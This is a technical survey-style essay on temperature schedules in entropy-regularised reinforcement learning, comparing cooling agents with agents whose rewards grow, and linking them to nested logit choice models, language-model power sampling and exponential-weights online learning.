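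The theory also assumes that the agent's policy stays close to the best policy for the current β. This assumption failed badly when Yu and colleagues used SAC to train a simulated two-legged robot to walk, starting at a temperature of 1. After about a million steps, the robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, which prolonged the episode and increased its total entropy bonus. By two million steps, the lower temperature had made the entropy bonus very small, but the robot still hadn't fully abandoned the habit. Its behaviour reflected earlier, higher temperatures, so no constant-temperature solution for its current β would have described it.

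### When the agent foresees the schedule

A schedule-aware planner takes into account that its temperature will be lower at later steps. In the example of Zhang and colleagues, suppose β is 1 at the first choice and 2 at the second. A constant-temperature planner uses β = 1 for both and goes to the good state 42 per cent of the time. A schedule-aware planner has the same temperature at the first choice, but its plan uses β = 2 for the second, which makes higher-reward actions more likely there and gives entropy less weight. It therefore goes to the good state 69 per cent of the time.

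*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the soft recursion for a decision tree in which every node has its own inverse temperature β. Ortega and Braun interpret β as a computing resource, roughly the number of options an agent samples before taking the best. At β = ∞, the agent is a perfect maximiser. At β = 0, the node's value is an average, as when a die decides the next move, and at β = −∞, an opponent picks the worst outcome for the agent. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses the same kind of tree. A cooling schedule is the special case in which β depends only on the number of steps taken.

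To compare this agent with one whose rewards grow, multiply the soft backup by β_t:

β_t Q_t = β_t r + γ (β_t/β_{t+1}) E[β_{t+1} V_{t+1}].

The ratio β_t/β_{t+1} appears because the next step's soft value comes with β_{t+1}, not β_t. Now take an agent with inverse temperature 1 and reward β_t r at step t, which foresees how its rewards will grow. With primes for its values, its soft backup is

Q′_t = β_t r + γ E[V′_{t+1}].

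This equation has no such ratio. At the last decision, where there is no future term, the agents choose alike, and V′ equals βV. At the decision before that, the log-odds of action a against action b differ between the agents by

γ (1 − β_t/β_{t+1}) × (E[V′_{t+1} | a] − E[V′_{t+1} | b]).

If the temperature is falling, the first bracket is positive, so the agent with growing rewards is more likely than the other agent to choose the action with the higher expected soft value. The two agents choose identically at this step only if every action leads to the same expected soft value. At earlier steps, the agents also assign different values to later states, and these differences would have to cancel exactly for their choices to match. If actions never affect the next state, the condition holds at every step and the problem reduces to a series of one-step choices.

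The agents disagree because one of them looks forward to larger rewards. The cooling agent knows that its rewards will stay the same and only its interest in entropy will shrink. Suppose β grows by a factor g at every step and γ is 0.99. The table shows how much each agent cares about a unit of reward and a unit of entropy 100 steps ahead, compared with the same unit now:

| g | Cooling agent: reward | Cooling agent: entropy | Growing rewards: reward | Growing rewards: entropy |
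|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1.001 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1.02 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.37 |

In each row, both agents have the same ratio of reward weight to entropy weight, which in the third row is about 2.7, or 1.01 to the power of 100. Because the ratios match, the agents would choose the same way at step 100 if that were the last step. But the agent with growing rewards gives both the reward and the entropy at that step more weight when choosing its current action. At g = 1.01, it gives a reward 100 steps away almost as much weight as an immediate one, and at g = 1.02 it gives the distant reward more. In an endless task with g = 1.02, its total discounted reward may be infinite, while the cooling agent's stays finite.

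The mismatch occurs even when the objective doesn't include entropy. A planner that uses ordinary optimal values can ignore its temperature schedule, because those values assume it will choose perfectly later. But it must account for any future growth in its rewards, because a large reward later may justify a sacrifice now. A planner of this kind with a falling temperature therefore makes the same choices as one with growing rewards only if the second doesn't foresee the growth.

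### Changing the discount factor

The first repair follows directly from the scaled soft backup. Let the fixed-temperature agent have reward β_t r at step t, and let it discount the next step by

γ_t = γ β_t/β_{t+1}

instead of γ. Its soft backup is then the same equation as the cooling agent's. Since the agents agree at the last step, they agree at the one before it, and so on back to the first. The argument also works for both kinds of agent that leave entropy out of their values, because each step passes on a maximum or an average that scales with the values.

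If the inverse temperature grows geometrically, as β_t = β_0 g^t, the ratio of successive inverse temperatures is constant, and so is the changed discount factor, γ/g. With γ = 0.99 and g = 1.01, this factor is about 0.980. An agent with growing rewards therefore has to discount the future more heavily to imitate a cooling agent.

The cooling agent still weights a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. The imitation gives that reward the same weight, because its heavier discount, (γ/g)^k, cancels the g^k growth in its reward factor. The growing factor doesn't multiply entropy, so the weight on entropy is (γ/g)^k, which falls faster than the weight on rewards.

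The agent's objective confirms the result without any recursion. A cooling agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t (r_t + H_t/β_t),

where H_t is the entropy of its policy at step t. Taking 1/β_t out of each bracket gives

Σ_t (γ^t/β_t)(β_t r_t + H_t).

This is the objective of an agent that has inverse temperature 1, receives reward β_t r_t, and weights step t by γ^t/β_t. The weight changes by a factor of γβ_t/β_{t+1} from one step to the next, as before.

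Two explanations can therefore fit the same record of choices. If the temperature falls by 1 per cent per step within an episode, so that β grows geometrically, a schedule-aware agent with discount factor 0.99 behaves exactly like a constant-temperature agent with discount factor 0.980 whose rewards grow by 1 per cent per step. An observer can reject the second description if they know from elsewhere that the discount factor is 0.99, but not if they estimate it from the same choices.

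The repair has a limit if the temperature rises. If β is multiplied at every step by a factor smaller than γ, the changed discount factor exceeds 1. The cooling formula then describes a heating agent that gives more weight to entropy the further in the future it is, and in an endless task the agent's objective may have no finite value.

### Adding a reward for the next state

The second repair leaves the discount factor at γ and adds a term to the reward. Suppose the fixed-temperature agent receives, at step t,

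β_t r(s,a) + γ (β_t − β_{t+1}) V_{t+1}(s′),

where V_{t+1} is the cooling agent's soft value. The added term equals γ(β_t/β_{t+1} − 1) times β_{t+1}V_{t+1}, which is exactly what the simple imitation lacked. Working backwards from the last step shows that the agents agree everywhere.

When the temperature falls, β_t − β_{t+1} is negative, so the term penalises moves to states with high positive soft values. This offsets the excessive weight that an agent puts on good futures when it expects its rewards to grow. The penalty depends on where an action leads, so two actions that earn nothing now can receive different penalties, which rescaling the reward could not produce. Computing the penalty requires first solving the planning problem of the agent with the falling temperature.

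Ortega and Braun derive a related correction in their undiscounted trees. When the inverse temperature changes from α to β, subtracting (1/α − 1/β) log(p/q) from each option's utility keeps the choice probabilities the same. Here p is the option's probability and q is its probability under a reference distribution, which describes what happens when nobody exerts control.

In a one-step choice, p is proportional to q exp(αu), and the corrected utility works out to (α/β)u plus a constant. This is the familiar rescaling. In a tree, p also reflects the value of what comes next. Replacing log(p/q) with its expression in soft values gives the corrected reward for a step from node s to node s′ as

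(α/β_s) R − (1 − α/β_s)(V(s′) − V(s)),

where β_s is the new inverse temperature at node s, R is the original reward and V is the soft value in the original tree. The first term rescales the reward. The second depends on the change in soft value, and no choice of reward factor can reproduce it in general. That some reward reproduces the behaviour at a fixed temperature is unsurprising, since Belomestny and colleagues describe a whole family of rewards that fit any given softmax policy. The repair matters because its extra term shows what a growing factor alone leaves out.

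### Schedules that do not follow the agent's time

A temperature that falls during planning does not necessarily fall as the agent acts. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, analyse soft value iteration, which computes values by repeatedly applying the soft backup to every state. They lower the temperature from one round of backups to the next, but these rounds are steps of a calculation that may finish before the agent takes any action.

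Lowering the temperature with each round of backups produces the values of a schedule-aware agent that expects its temperature to rise, because backups work backwards from the final decision. The first round computes the value of having one decision left, the second the value of having two, and so on. After N rounds, the last and coldest round sets the temperature for the agent's first decision, and the first and hottest round sets it for the last.

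This reading helps explain the convergence rates that Smirnova and Dohmatob prove. Entropy k steps ahead has weight γ^k times the temperature from k rounds earlier. If the temperature falls proportionally more slowly than γ^k, the nearest steps dominate, and the error relative to ordinary optimal values shrinks as fast as the temperature, for example like 1/N when the temperature is proportional to 1/N. If the temperature falls faster than γ^k, the most distant steps dominate, and the error shrinks like γ^N, as it would without any entropy. In both cases the temperature goes to zero and the values approach the ordinary optimum, so the reversed order doesn't affect the final answer, but it does matter if someone stops the calculation early and interprets the values as those of a cooling agent.

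So far, β_t has depended on the step number, so an agent that replans at step 10 expects the same temperatures for the remaining steps as it did at step 0. Suppose instead that the schedule restarts at every step. The agent then always acts at temperature β_0, so it never becomes less random, even though it plans at each step as if its temperature will fall from then on.

In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) model such cases by letting an agent discount rewards and entropy by different functions of the delay. The cooling agent in the table also discounts them differently, but its schedule is tied to fixed time steps, so it has no reason to change its plan. When the weights depend on the delay from the present, the agent weighs reward against entropy at step 20 differently when it plans at step 0 than when it plans at step 19, and it may abandon a plan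 it once preferred. Cao and Wang contrast a precommitted plan, which is best as judged at the start and binds the agent afterwards, with an equilibrium policy, under which the agent never gains by deviating at one step if it follows the policy at all the others.

An equilibrium provably exists in the entropy-regularised model, and the iterative method for finding it converges exponentially when discounting is strong enough. In a two-state example with weak discounting and only one equilibrium, the method can end up alternating between two other policies. To compare a relative cooling schedule with growing rewards, an observer would therefore need to know the agent's temperature, its rewards, and how it accounts for the choices its later selves will make.

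### Learning reward and entropy separately

For any fixed policy and constant temperature α, the soft value of an action splits into two parts:

Q = Q_r + α Q_e.

Q_r is the expected discounted reward, and Q_e is the expected discounted entropy from the next step onwards. Most maximum-entropy algorithms learn only the sum, Q_r + αQ_e. If α drops from 0.2 to 0.1 during training, the correct sum changes by 0.1 times Q_e in every state, even if the policy hasn't changed, and the agent must revise its estimates. Scaling the reward by β = 1/α instead doesn't avoid this, because the sum becomes βQ_r + Q_e, and its reward term changes with β.

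Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, avoid the moving target by learning Q_r and Q_e separately. Neither estimate includes the temperature. Their algorithm combines the two only when updating the policy, so a new temperature takes effect at once and the stored values remain valid for the policy they describe. To adjust the temperature, the algorithm uses Q_e to compare the total discounted entropy along a trajectory with a budget, whereas the standard method compares the entropy of single choices with a target.

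DSAC-E, an extension of the DSAC-T algorithm, matched or beat all seven competitors on each of eight simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. On the humanoid robot, its average return was 12,542, against 10,829 for DSAC-T. The lead was about 22 per cent on a four-legged robot and 21 per cent on a two-legged walker. On the double pendulum, DSAC-E tied with several others.

Separating the two values accounts for 331 of the 1,713 points gained on the humanoid task. The stricter entropy target chosen for that task raised DSAC-T's return from 10,829 to 11,455, the separation raised it to 11,786, and the trajectory budget raised it to 12,542. The standard deviation across runs was 404 without the separation and 374 with it, so five runs are too few to say with confidence that the separation helped. The result is compatible with the idea that moving targets harm learning, but most of the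 improvement came from how much entropy the agent had and how it distributed that entropy.

DSAC-E also still plans for a constant temperature. When its temperature changes, it applies the new temperature to all of Q_e, as though every later choice would be made at that temperature. A version that accounted for the schedule would have to weight the entropy at each future step by that step's temperature before summing. The learned value would then depend on the schedule again, so any change to the schedule would also change the learning target.

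## A two-stage example and its counterpart in the nested logit model

A task with two successive choices is enough to distinguish an agent that plans for its temperature to fall from one that plans for rewards to grow. The agent first picks A or B, for no reward. A leads to a single option worth 1, while B leads to a choice between two options worth 1 each. The agent doesn't discount, so its total reward is 1 either way, and it can prefer B only for the entropy of choosing between B's two options. An agent whose values leave out entropy picks B half the time at any temperature.

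The next four agents do include entropy in their values. The constant-temperature agent has β = 3 throughout. The growing-reward agent has β = 1 throughout, but its reward factor rises from 1 to 3 between the two choices, and its values account for this rise. The cooling agent has fixed rewards, but its β rises from 1 to 3 between the two choices, and its values account for that rise. The stale-value agent makes both choices at β = 3 using values computed at β = 1, as can happen when an engineer lowers an agent's temperature after training.

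| Agent | β at the first choice | β assumed for the second choice | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-temperature | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.23 | 66.7% |
| Growing-reward | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.69 | 66.7% |
| Cooling | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.23 | 55.8% |
| Stale-value | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.69 | 88.9% |

B's extra option raises B's soft value by (log 2)/β₂, where β₂ is the inverse temperature that the agent assumes for the second choice. The agent multiplies this advantage by β₁, its inverse temperature at the first choice, so the log-odds of B against A are (β₁/β₂) log 2.

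For the constant-temperature and growing-reward agents, the ratio is 1, so the odds are 2 to 1 and B's two options count as two. Any other constant β would give the same odds. The cooling agent values B using the low entropy weight it will have at the second choice, so the extra option adds only 0.23 to B's value. It acts on that small advantage while its choices are still quite random, so its odds are the cube root of 2, or 1.26 to 1, as if B contained 1.26 options. The stale-value agent adds 0.69 for the extra option, which is correct for an agent at β = 1, but then chooses with three times the intended precision. Its odds are 2³, or 8 to 1.

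The cooling agent picks B 55.8 per cent of the time because it anticipates that β will rise from 1 to 3. The same agent would pick B two thirds of the time if it expected β to stay at 1.

### Odds between whole paths

Suppose the agent receives reward r(i) for choosing branch i at the first stage and u(i,j) for choosing option j within that branch at the second. Let W_i be the sum of exp(β_1 u(i,j)) over the options in branch i.

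Take a growing-reward agent with inverse temperature 1 and rewards β_0 r(i) and β_1 u(i,j). Its soft value for branch i is log W_i, so it picks the branch with probability proportional to exp(β_0 r(i)) W_i. Within the branch, it picks option j with probability exp(β_1 u(i,j))/W_i. Multiplying the two cancels W_i:

P(i,j) ∝ exp(β_0 r(i) + β_1 u(i,j)).

The odds between two paths depend only on the rewards along those two paths.

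For the cooling agent, the soft value is (1/β_1) log W_i and the inverse temperature at the first choice is β_0, so W_i enters the first choice with the power β_0/β_1. The cancellation is incomplete:

P(i,j) ∝ exp(β_0 r(i) + β_1 u(i,j)) × W_i^(β_0/β_1 − 1).

When the temperature falls, the power is negative, so a path becomes less likely as its branch gains other good options. In the A/B tree, the growing-reward agent takes each of the three paths a third of the time. The cooling agent takes the path through A 44.2 per cent of the time and each path through B 27.9 per cent.

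The same thing happens in longer tasks if each action has a deterministic result. The soft value of each state appears twice in a path's probability, once when the agent chooses to enter the state and once when it chooses how to leave. These two appearances cancel at a constant temperature, but if the temperature changes between the two choices, the term (β_t − β_{t+1})V_{t+1} remains. A fixed-temperature agent needs this term as a penalty in its reward to imitate a cooling agent.

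Transport researchers use the constant-temperature version, which they call the recursive logit model, to predict drivers' routes through a road network. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) describes a driver who chooses one road link at a time, considering both the link's utility and the soft value of what follows. The probability of a whole route depends on its total utility and on the soft value of the starting point, which all routes share. The link-by-link model is therefore equivalent to a single softmax choice among all possible routes, and researchers can fit it without listing the routes.

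### The option-deletion test

If we remove one of B's two options and tell the agents, the growing-reward agent takes each remaining path half the time, so its odds of A against the surviving B path stay at 1:1. The cooling agent's odds fall from 1.59:1 to 1:1. The deleted path had 27.9 per cent of the cooling agent's choices, of which 22.1 percentage points go to the surviving B path and 5.8 to A. The stale-value agent's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and most of the deleted path's share goes to A.

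The observer doesn't need to know any of the rewards, and they needn't be equal. Let q be the share of choices within B that went to the surviving option before the deletion. For a cooling agent, the deletion multiplies the odds of A against that option by

q^(1 − β_0/β_1).

In the example, q is 1/2 and β_0/β_1 is 1/3, so the factor is 0.63 and the odds fall from 1.59 to 1. For an undiscounted agent at constant temperature, the factor is 1 no matter how its rewards grow. An observer who measures q and the change in the odds can solve for β_0/β_1. Here, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect the change four times out of five, given about 300 choices ending on A or the surviving option before the deletion and about 300 after it.

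The agent must learn of the deletion before its first choice. If it learns only on reaching B, the growing-reward agent still goes to B two thirds of the time, and the odds of A against the surviving option fall to 1 to 2 even without cooling.

Aversion to large choice sets can also have the same effect as cooling. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) adds a term to the value of each state that depends on the logarithm of the number of options there. An agent that has β = 1 throughout and subtracts two thirds of that logarithm has the same choice probabilities in the A/B tree as the cooling agent, both before and after the deletion. The two agents differ if B gains an option worth −10. The cooling agent will almost never take that option, so its probability of choosing B stays at 55.8 per cent. The choice-averse agent's probability of choosing B drops to 49.0 per cent because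 B now has three options instead of two.

### The cooling agent as a nested logit model

Ordinary logit implies that the odds between two options never depend on a third, which is unrealistic when some options resemble each other. If a city adds a second bus line, it probably takes more passengers from the first line than from cars. Economists handle this with the nested logit model, which puts similar options into groups called nests. Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, writes the model with a scale μ_0 for the choice among nests and a scale μ_m for the choice within nest m. Leaving out utility that belongs to a nest as a whole, the steps are:

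within nest m: P(j | m) ∝ exp(μ_m V_j)

logsum: I_m = log Σ_j exp(μ_m V_j)

among nests: P(m) ∝ exp(μ_0 I_m/μ_m).

Replacing μ_0 with β_0 and μ_m with β_1 gives the cooling agent's equations. The logsum is log W_m, and dividing it by μ_m gives the soft value. In the upper choice, the logsum is multiplied by μ_0/μ_m, or β_0/β_1, which is 1/3 in the A/B tree.

In a nested logit model, the scales can't fall from the root of the tree to the options. Hess derives this from the noise in the utilities. The options in a nest share part of their noise, and only the rest varies within the nest, so the variance there can't be larger than at the root. A rise in β from 1 to 3 lowers the variance of the noise from 1.64 to 0.18. B's two options share the remaining 1.46, so their noise has a correlation of 0.89.

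The cooling agent's behaviour can also be explained without a falling temperature. Hess notes that the nested logit model describes a single choice among the final options, and that the levels are only factors of its probability. Someone who chooses once among the three options, and finds the two in B very similar, can have the same choice probabilities as a planner whose temperature falls. The deletion test would give the same result for both. To rule out the similarity explanation, an observer needs to know that the agent chooses in two stages, or that B's options are no more similar to each other than to A's option.

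An observer who doesn't know the tree can recover the groups from the choices. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) treats two options as similar if the odds of choosing one over the other don't depend on what else is on the menu. For the cooling agent, B's two options pass this test because removing A doesn't change their odds, but A and either of B's options fail it.

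If the temperature rises between the choices, the multiplier exceeds 1, and adding an option to B can make the agent more likely to choose the option already there. Suppose A's option is worth 2, B's options are worth 1 each, and β falls from 3 to 1. The agent chooses B's option 4.7 per cent of the time when there is only one, but chooses each of them 14.2 per cent of the time when there are two. An agent that picks the best of several noisy utilities can't behave like this, because a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. Economists therefore usually restrict the multiplier to at most 1. For a planner, a larger multiplier may just mean that it expects to choose more randomly later.

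### Which scales the choices determine

As with one-step choices, researchers have to fix one scale, and Hess shows that one is enough for a tree with any number of levels. Once that scale is fixed, the choices determine the ratios of scales along each chain from the root to an option. A nest with only one option is an exception, because its scale cancels. In the A/B tree, all the evidence of cooling comes from B, since A's value is 1 at any later temperature.

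With more branches, we can use the ratios to test the cooling explanation. If β depends only on the number of steps taken, the multiplier must be the same in every branch that offers a choice at the next step. Different multipliers would rule out a common schedule but would still be compatible with a temperature that depends on the state, as in Hu and colleagues' method.

In deeper trees, the meaning of a reported ratio depends on the software. Some programs divide the parent level's scale by the level's own scale, and others divide the root's scale by it. Suppose the reported ratios are 0.5 for the upper level and 0.8 for the lower. If the program used the parent's scale, β goes from 1 to 2 to 2.5 and the agent cools throughout. If it used the root's scale, β goes from 1 to 2 to 1.25 and the agent warms up again at the end.

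Fixing a different scale changes only the units. Hess distinguishes this from a second form of the model, still common in transport planning, that doesn't divide utilities by their nest's parameter. In this form, utilities within every nest have scale 1, and the logsum enters the upper choice with a free multiplier λ. Hess uses estimates that Hensher and Greene published in 2002 to show that the two forms are different models, though researchers have often described them as normalisations of the same one. When the nesting parameters were equal across branches, both forms had a log-likelihood of −190.18. When the parameters could vary while the coefficients on the options' attributes stayed common, the divided form reached −188.43 and the undivided form −184.31. If the forms differed only in units, these two likelihoods would be equal.

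For a planner with rewards at both stages, omitting the division replaces cooling with discounting. If the undivided form uses the same coefficient θ for both rewards, it gives branch i the weight

exp(θ r(i) + λ log Σ_j exp(θ u(i,j))).

This is exactly the first choice of an agent with constant inverse temperature θ and discount factor λ. The undiscounted cooling agent has

exp(β_0 r(i) + (β_0/β_1) log Σ_j exp(β_1 u(i,j))).

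The cooling agent and the discounting agent both have a multiplier below 1 on the logsum. But the cooling agent responds more strongly to a unit of reward at the second choice than at the first, while the discounting agent responds equally strongly at both choices.

### Cooling or discounting

If the agent discounts by γ between the two choices, the multiplier on the logsum becomes γβ_0/β_1. This holds for any reward factors at the two stages, since they change the rewards inside the logsum but leave its multiplier alone. The deletion test therefore separates cooling from growing rewards if the observer knows γ. If not, a multiplier of 1/3 has many explanations:

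| Discount factor γ | Change in β |
|---|---|
| 1 | triples |
| 0.9 | rises 2.7-fold |
| 2/3 | doubles |
| 1/3 | none |

If γ is at most 1, the observer can still conclude that β rose by no more than a factor of three. A multiplier above 1 would show that the temperature rose, because discounting alone can't produce one.

If the reward factor is known to be constant, the discount factor can be measured separately by offering the agent a choice between a guaranteed reward now and a guaranteed reward at the next step. Otherwise, this choice measures only γ times the growth in the reward factor. For example, with the changed discount factor from the previous section, an agent with constant β = 1, γ = 1/3 and tripling rewards has the same choice probabilities as an undiscounted agent whose β rises from 1 to 3. Both give a guaranteed later reward of 1 a weight of 1 at the first choice, and they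 also agree on every other choice in the two-stage task, including after a deletion.

### Lowering the temperature of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. Users can usually set a temperature, which raises these probabilities to the power α = 1/temperature and rescales them to add up to one. With α above 1, likely tokens become more likely. Setting the temperature this way makes the model behave like the stale-value agent, so it is not a reliable way to favour the model's most probable texts.

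We can treat the unmodified model as a planner with β = 1 whose reward for each token is the logarithm of that token's probability. The probabilities at each step add up to one, so the soft value of every unfinished text is log 1, or zero, and the planner chooses each token with the same probability as the model. Lowering the token temperature raises β to α but keeps the values computed at β = 1. A planner that recomputed its values at β = α would instead sample complete texts from the power distribution, in which each text's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to the power α.

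Suppose a model generates three two-token texts with probability 1/3 each, one starting with A and two with B. The odds that the first token is B are 2 to 1. With α = 3, the token-level rule cubes these odds, raising them to 8 to 1. Cubing the probabilities of the complete texts instead leaves them equal, so the odds of B stay at 2 to 1.

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, give an example of this kind. A model asked to choose an action answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and otherwise gives an irrelevant answer. If a user lowers the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant answers, "close door" starts to disappear too, because the other two good answers both start with "tap" and their probabilities are pooled at the first token. The researchers instead trained models to approximate the power distribution by giving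 more weight to training texts that the original model found probable. On a multiple-choice test of analogies, this improved the accuracy of the language model GPT-2 by 10 per cent over token-level temperature.

The power distribution and token-level temperature can favour different first tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the text "ab" a weight of 0.40 and the texts "ba" and "bb" 0.25 each. (The weights add up to 0.9, but only their ratios matter here.) With α = 2, the power distribution gives "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so "a" is more likely. Token-level temperature adds the weights before squaring, which gives "b" a weight of 0.50² = 0.25 and makes it more likely than "a".

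Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive the missing correction in *Scalable Power Sampling*. Under the power distribution, a token's probability is proportional to its token-level weight times ζ, the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of its possible continuations. In the A/B tree with α = 3, A has one certain continuation, so its ζ is 1. B has two continuations with probability 1/2 each, so its ζ is 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. Multiplying the token-level odds of 8 to 1 for B over A by 1/4 gives 2 to 1. The two methods agree at the last token because nothing follows it.

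Computing ζ exactly is impossible for texts of realistic length, because the number of continuations is too large. Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeatedly picking a random point in a draft, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version by a rule that favours probable texts. This generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary writing. They used α = 4 and compared the method with token-level temperature and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they used to train the models on mathematics problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

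| Model | Unmodified | Token-level temperature 1/4 | Approximate power distribution | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Token-level temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement over the unmodified models. The approximate power distribution scored 1.5 to 14.7 points higher than token-level temperature in all nine comparisons on mathematics, programming and science questions. On a test of general helpfulness, it scored higher for two models and slightly lower for the third.

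These gains may not come from the power distribution itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the available methods don't reach it with realistic amounts of computation. In their tests at high α, Karan and Du's rewriting method accepted almost any more probable draft and got stuck. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many drafts in parallel and reweights them at each token, but in one of their runs with 64 drafts, the final texts descended from only six distinct beginnings. A cruder method, which kept the four most probable of 16 drafts every 64 tokens and copied them, scored 70.0 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for token-level temperature. The cruder method did worse than Power-SMC on the science questions for all three models.

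Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. On MATH500, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4 per cent after this training, compared with 75.4 per cent using token-level temperature. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6 per cent, above the 41.7 per cent from token-level temperature but below the 46.6 per cent from Power-SMC. With the untuned Qwen model, training collapsed and the model produced very short texts.

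The planner's values explain the collapse. At β = 1, continuing a text leaves its value unchanged, because the entropy of the next token exactly offsets its expected log-probability. At β = 4, entropy counts for only a quarter as much. If the model adds one of two equally likely tokens, the two resulting texts together have 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 of the weight the text would have had if it had stopped. Token-level temperature does not have this bias against longer texts, because it rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token.

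## Agents that learn from experience: scaling old rewards and new ones

The agents discussed so far had the values of their actions or could compute them by planning. A learning agent has to estimate values from the rewards it has received, so lowering the temperature and scaling up the rewards have different effects. The inverse temperature multiplies the stored values when the agent chooses an action, so lowering the temperature immediately affects everything the agent has learned. Raising the reward factor changes only the rewards that arrive afterwards, so values learned earlier keep their smaller scale until values learned from the new rewards replace them.

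The two agents can behave differently before any new reward arrives. If the change happens overnight, the cooling agent's first choice the next morning is already less random than its choices the evening before. The agent with growing rewards still chooses with the same probabilities, which change only after it receives an enlarged reward.

### The delta rule

Psychologists and engineers often model learning with the delta rule. The agent stores one value per action, and after each reward r it moves the value of the action it took part of the way towards r:

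Q ← Q + η(r − Q).

After receiving reward r, the agent replaces the old value Q with (1 − η)Q + ηr, where the learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. The agent therefore keeps a fraction 1 − η of the old value.

Multiplying every reward by a constant is still equivalent to multiplying β by that constant, as it was for planning agents, provided the starting values are multiplied by it too. Each update is a weighted average, so every later value is also multiplied by the constant. If the starting values are left unchanged, the two agents differ at first, and the difference fades as new rewards replace those values.

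A changing β breaks the equivalence. Let X_t = β_t Q_t be the exponent for some action at time t. If the agent takes that action and receives r_t, then

X_{t+1} = β_{t+1}[(1 − η)Q_t + ηr_t] = (β_{t+1}/β_t)(1 − η)X_t + ηβ_{t+1}r_t.

Compare an agent whose inverse temperature stays at 1 and whose reward at time t is β_{t+1}r_t. (The index is t + 1 because the reward first affects the choice at time t + 1.) Its exponent follows

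X′_{t+1} = (1 − η)X′_t + ηβ_{t+1}r_t.

The new reward enters both equations in the same way, but cooling also multiplies the old exponent by β_{t+1}/β_t.

For example, suppose η = 0.5 and each agent chooses between A and B. Both values start at 0, and B's stays there, while A gives a reward twice. The cooling agent receives 1 each time, and its β is 1 after the first reward and 4 after the second. The other agent keeps β = 1 and receives 1 and then 4.

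| | Cooling agent | Agent with growing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A after the first reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of A after the second reward | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| β at the next choice | 4 | 1 |
| Log-odds of A against B | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Probability of A | 95.3% | 90.5% |

The first reward contributes 1 to the log-odds of the cooling agent and 0.25 to those of the rescaling agent. The second contributes 2 to both.

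To match the cooling agent exactly, the agent with growing rewards would have to multiply the old value by (β_{t+1}/β_t)(1 − η), instead of 1 − η, before adding the new reward. In the example this factor is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the old value would double. The agent would also have to multiply the values of all the actions it did not take by β_{t+1}/β_t, which is 4 in the example. The planning agents' discount factor changes in a similar way, but the ratio is inverted here because it applies to the past. Under a slow schedule the change is small. If β grows by 1 per cent per step and η is 0.1, the agent keeps 90.9 per cent of the old value instead of 90 per cent.

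The mismatch is temporary if the factor stops changing. Once it is fixed at 4, each further reward from A halves the gap between the two agents' log-odds. With a learning rate of 0.01, halving the gap would take 69 rewards instead of one.

### Options the agent has not tried lately

The delta rule updates only the action the agent took, so after a change in the reward factor the stored values are on different scales. Suppose that an agent has learned that A pays 1 and B pays 0.8, and that the factor then jumps from 1 to 4. With η = 0.5, the probability of choosing A next is:

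| Since the change, the agent has | Cooling agent | Agent with growing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| received no reward | 69.0% | 55.0% |
| taken A once | 69.0% | 84.6% |
| taken B once | 69.0% | 26.9% |

One enlarged reward from B raises B's stored value from 0.8 to 2, while A's stays at 1. The agent now prefers the worse option only because it tried that option more recently. A change in temperature can't cause this reversal, because β multiplies both values equally.

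This assumes that the agent stores values. An agent might instead remember what happened, such as getting two sweets from A, and work out the value only when it chooses. If it comes to like sweets four times as much, its old experiences with sweets also count four times as much, and it again behaves like the cooling agent. We can therefore distinguish a change in motivation from cooling only if the agent turned its past rewards into values before the change.

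### Adding up every past reward

Online learning theory, which studies agents that must choose before they see each round's outcome, has a precise version of the same contrast. After each round, the agent learns the reward of every option, including those it did not choose. A standard method called exponential weights adds up each option's rewards, multiplies the totals by a learning rate, and chooses by softmax. The learning rate acts as an inverse temperature, so we write it as β_t.

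If β_t changes, there are two ways to apply it. Van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, set them side by side as "lazy" and "greedy" versions. After t rounds, the exponents for option a are

lazy: β_t Σ_s r_s(a)

greedy: Σ_s β_s r_s(a),

where s runs from 1 to t. The lazy version applies the current rate to the whole sum and is an instance of a general method called dual averaging. The greedy version applies to each payoff the rate in force when it arrived, and is an instance of mirror descent. Dual averaging is therefore a softmax agent with a changing temperature. Mirror descent is a softmax agent with a fixed temperature and a changing reward factor. As van der Hoeven and colleagues note, the two versions are equivalent if the rate is constant and the agent may use any distribution over the options.

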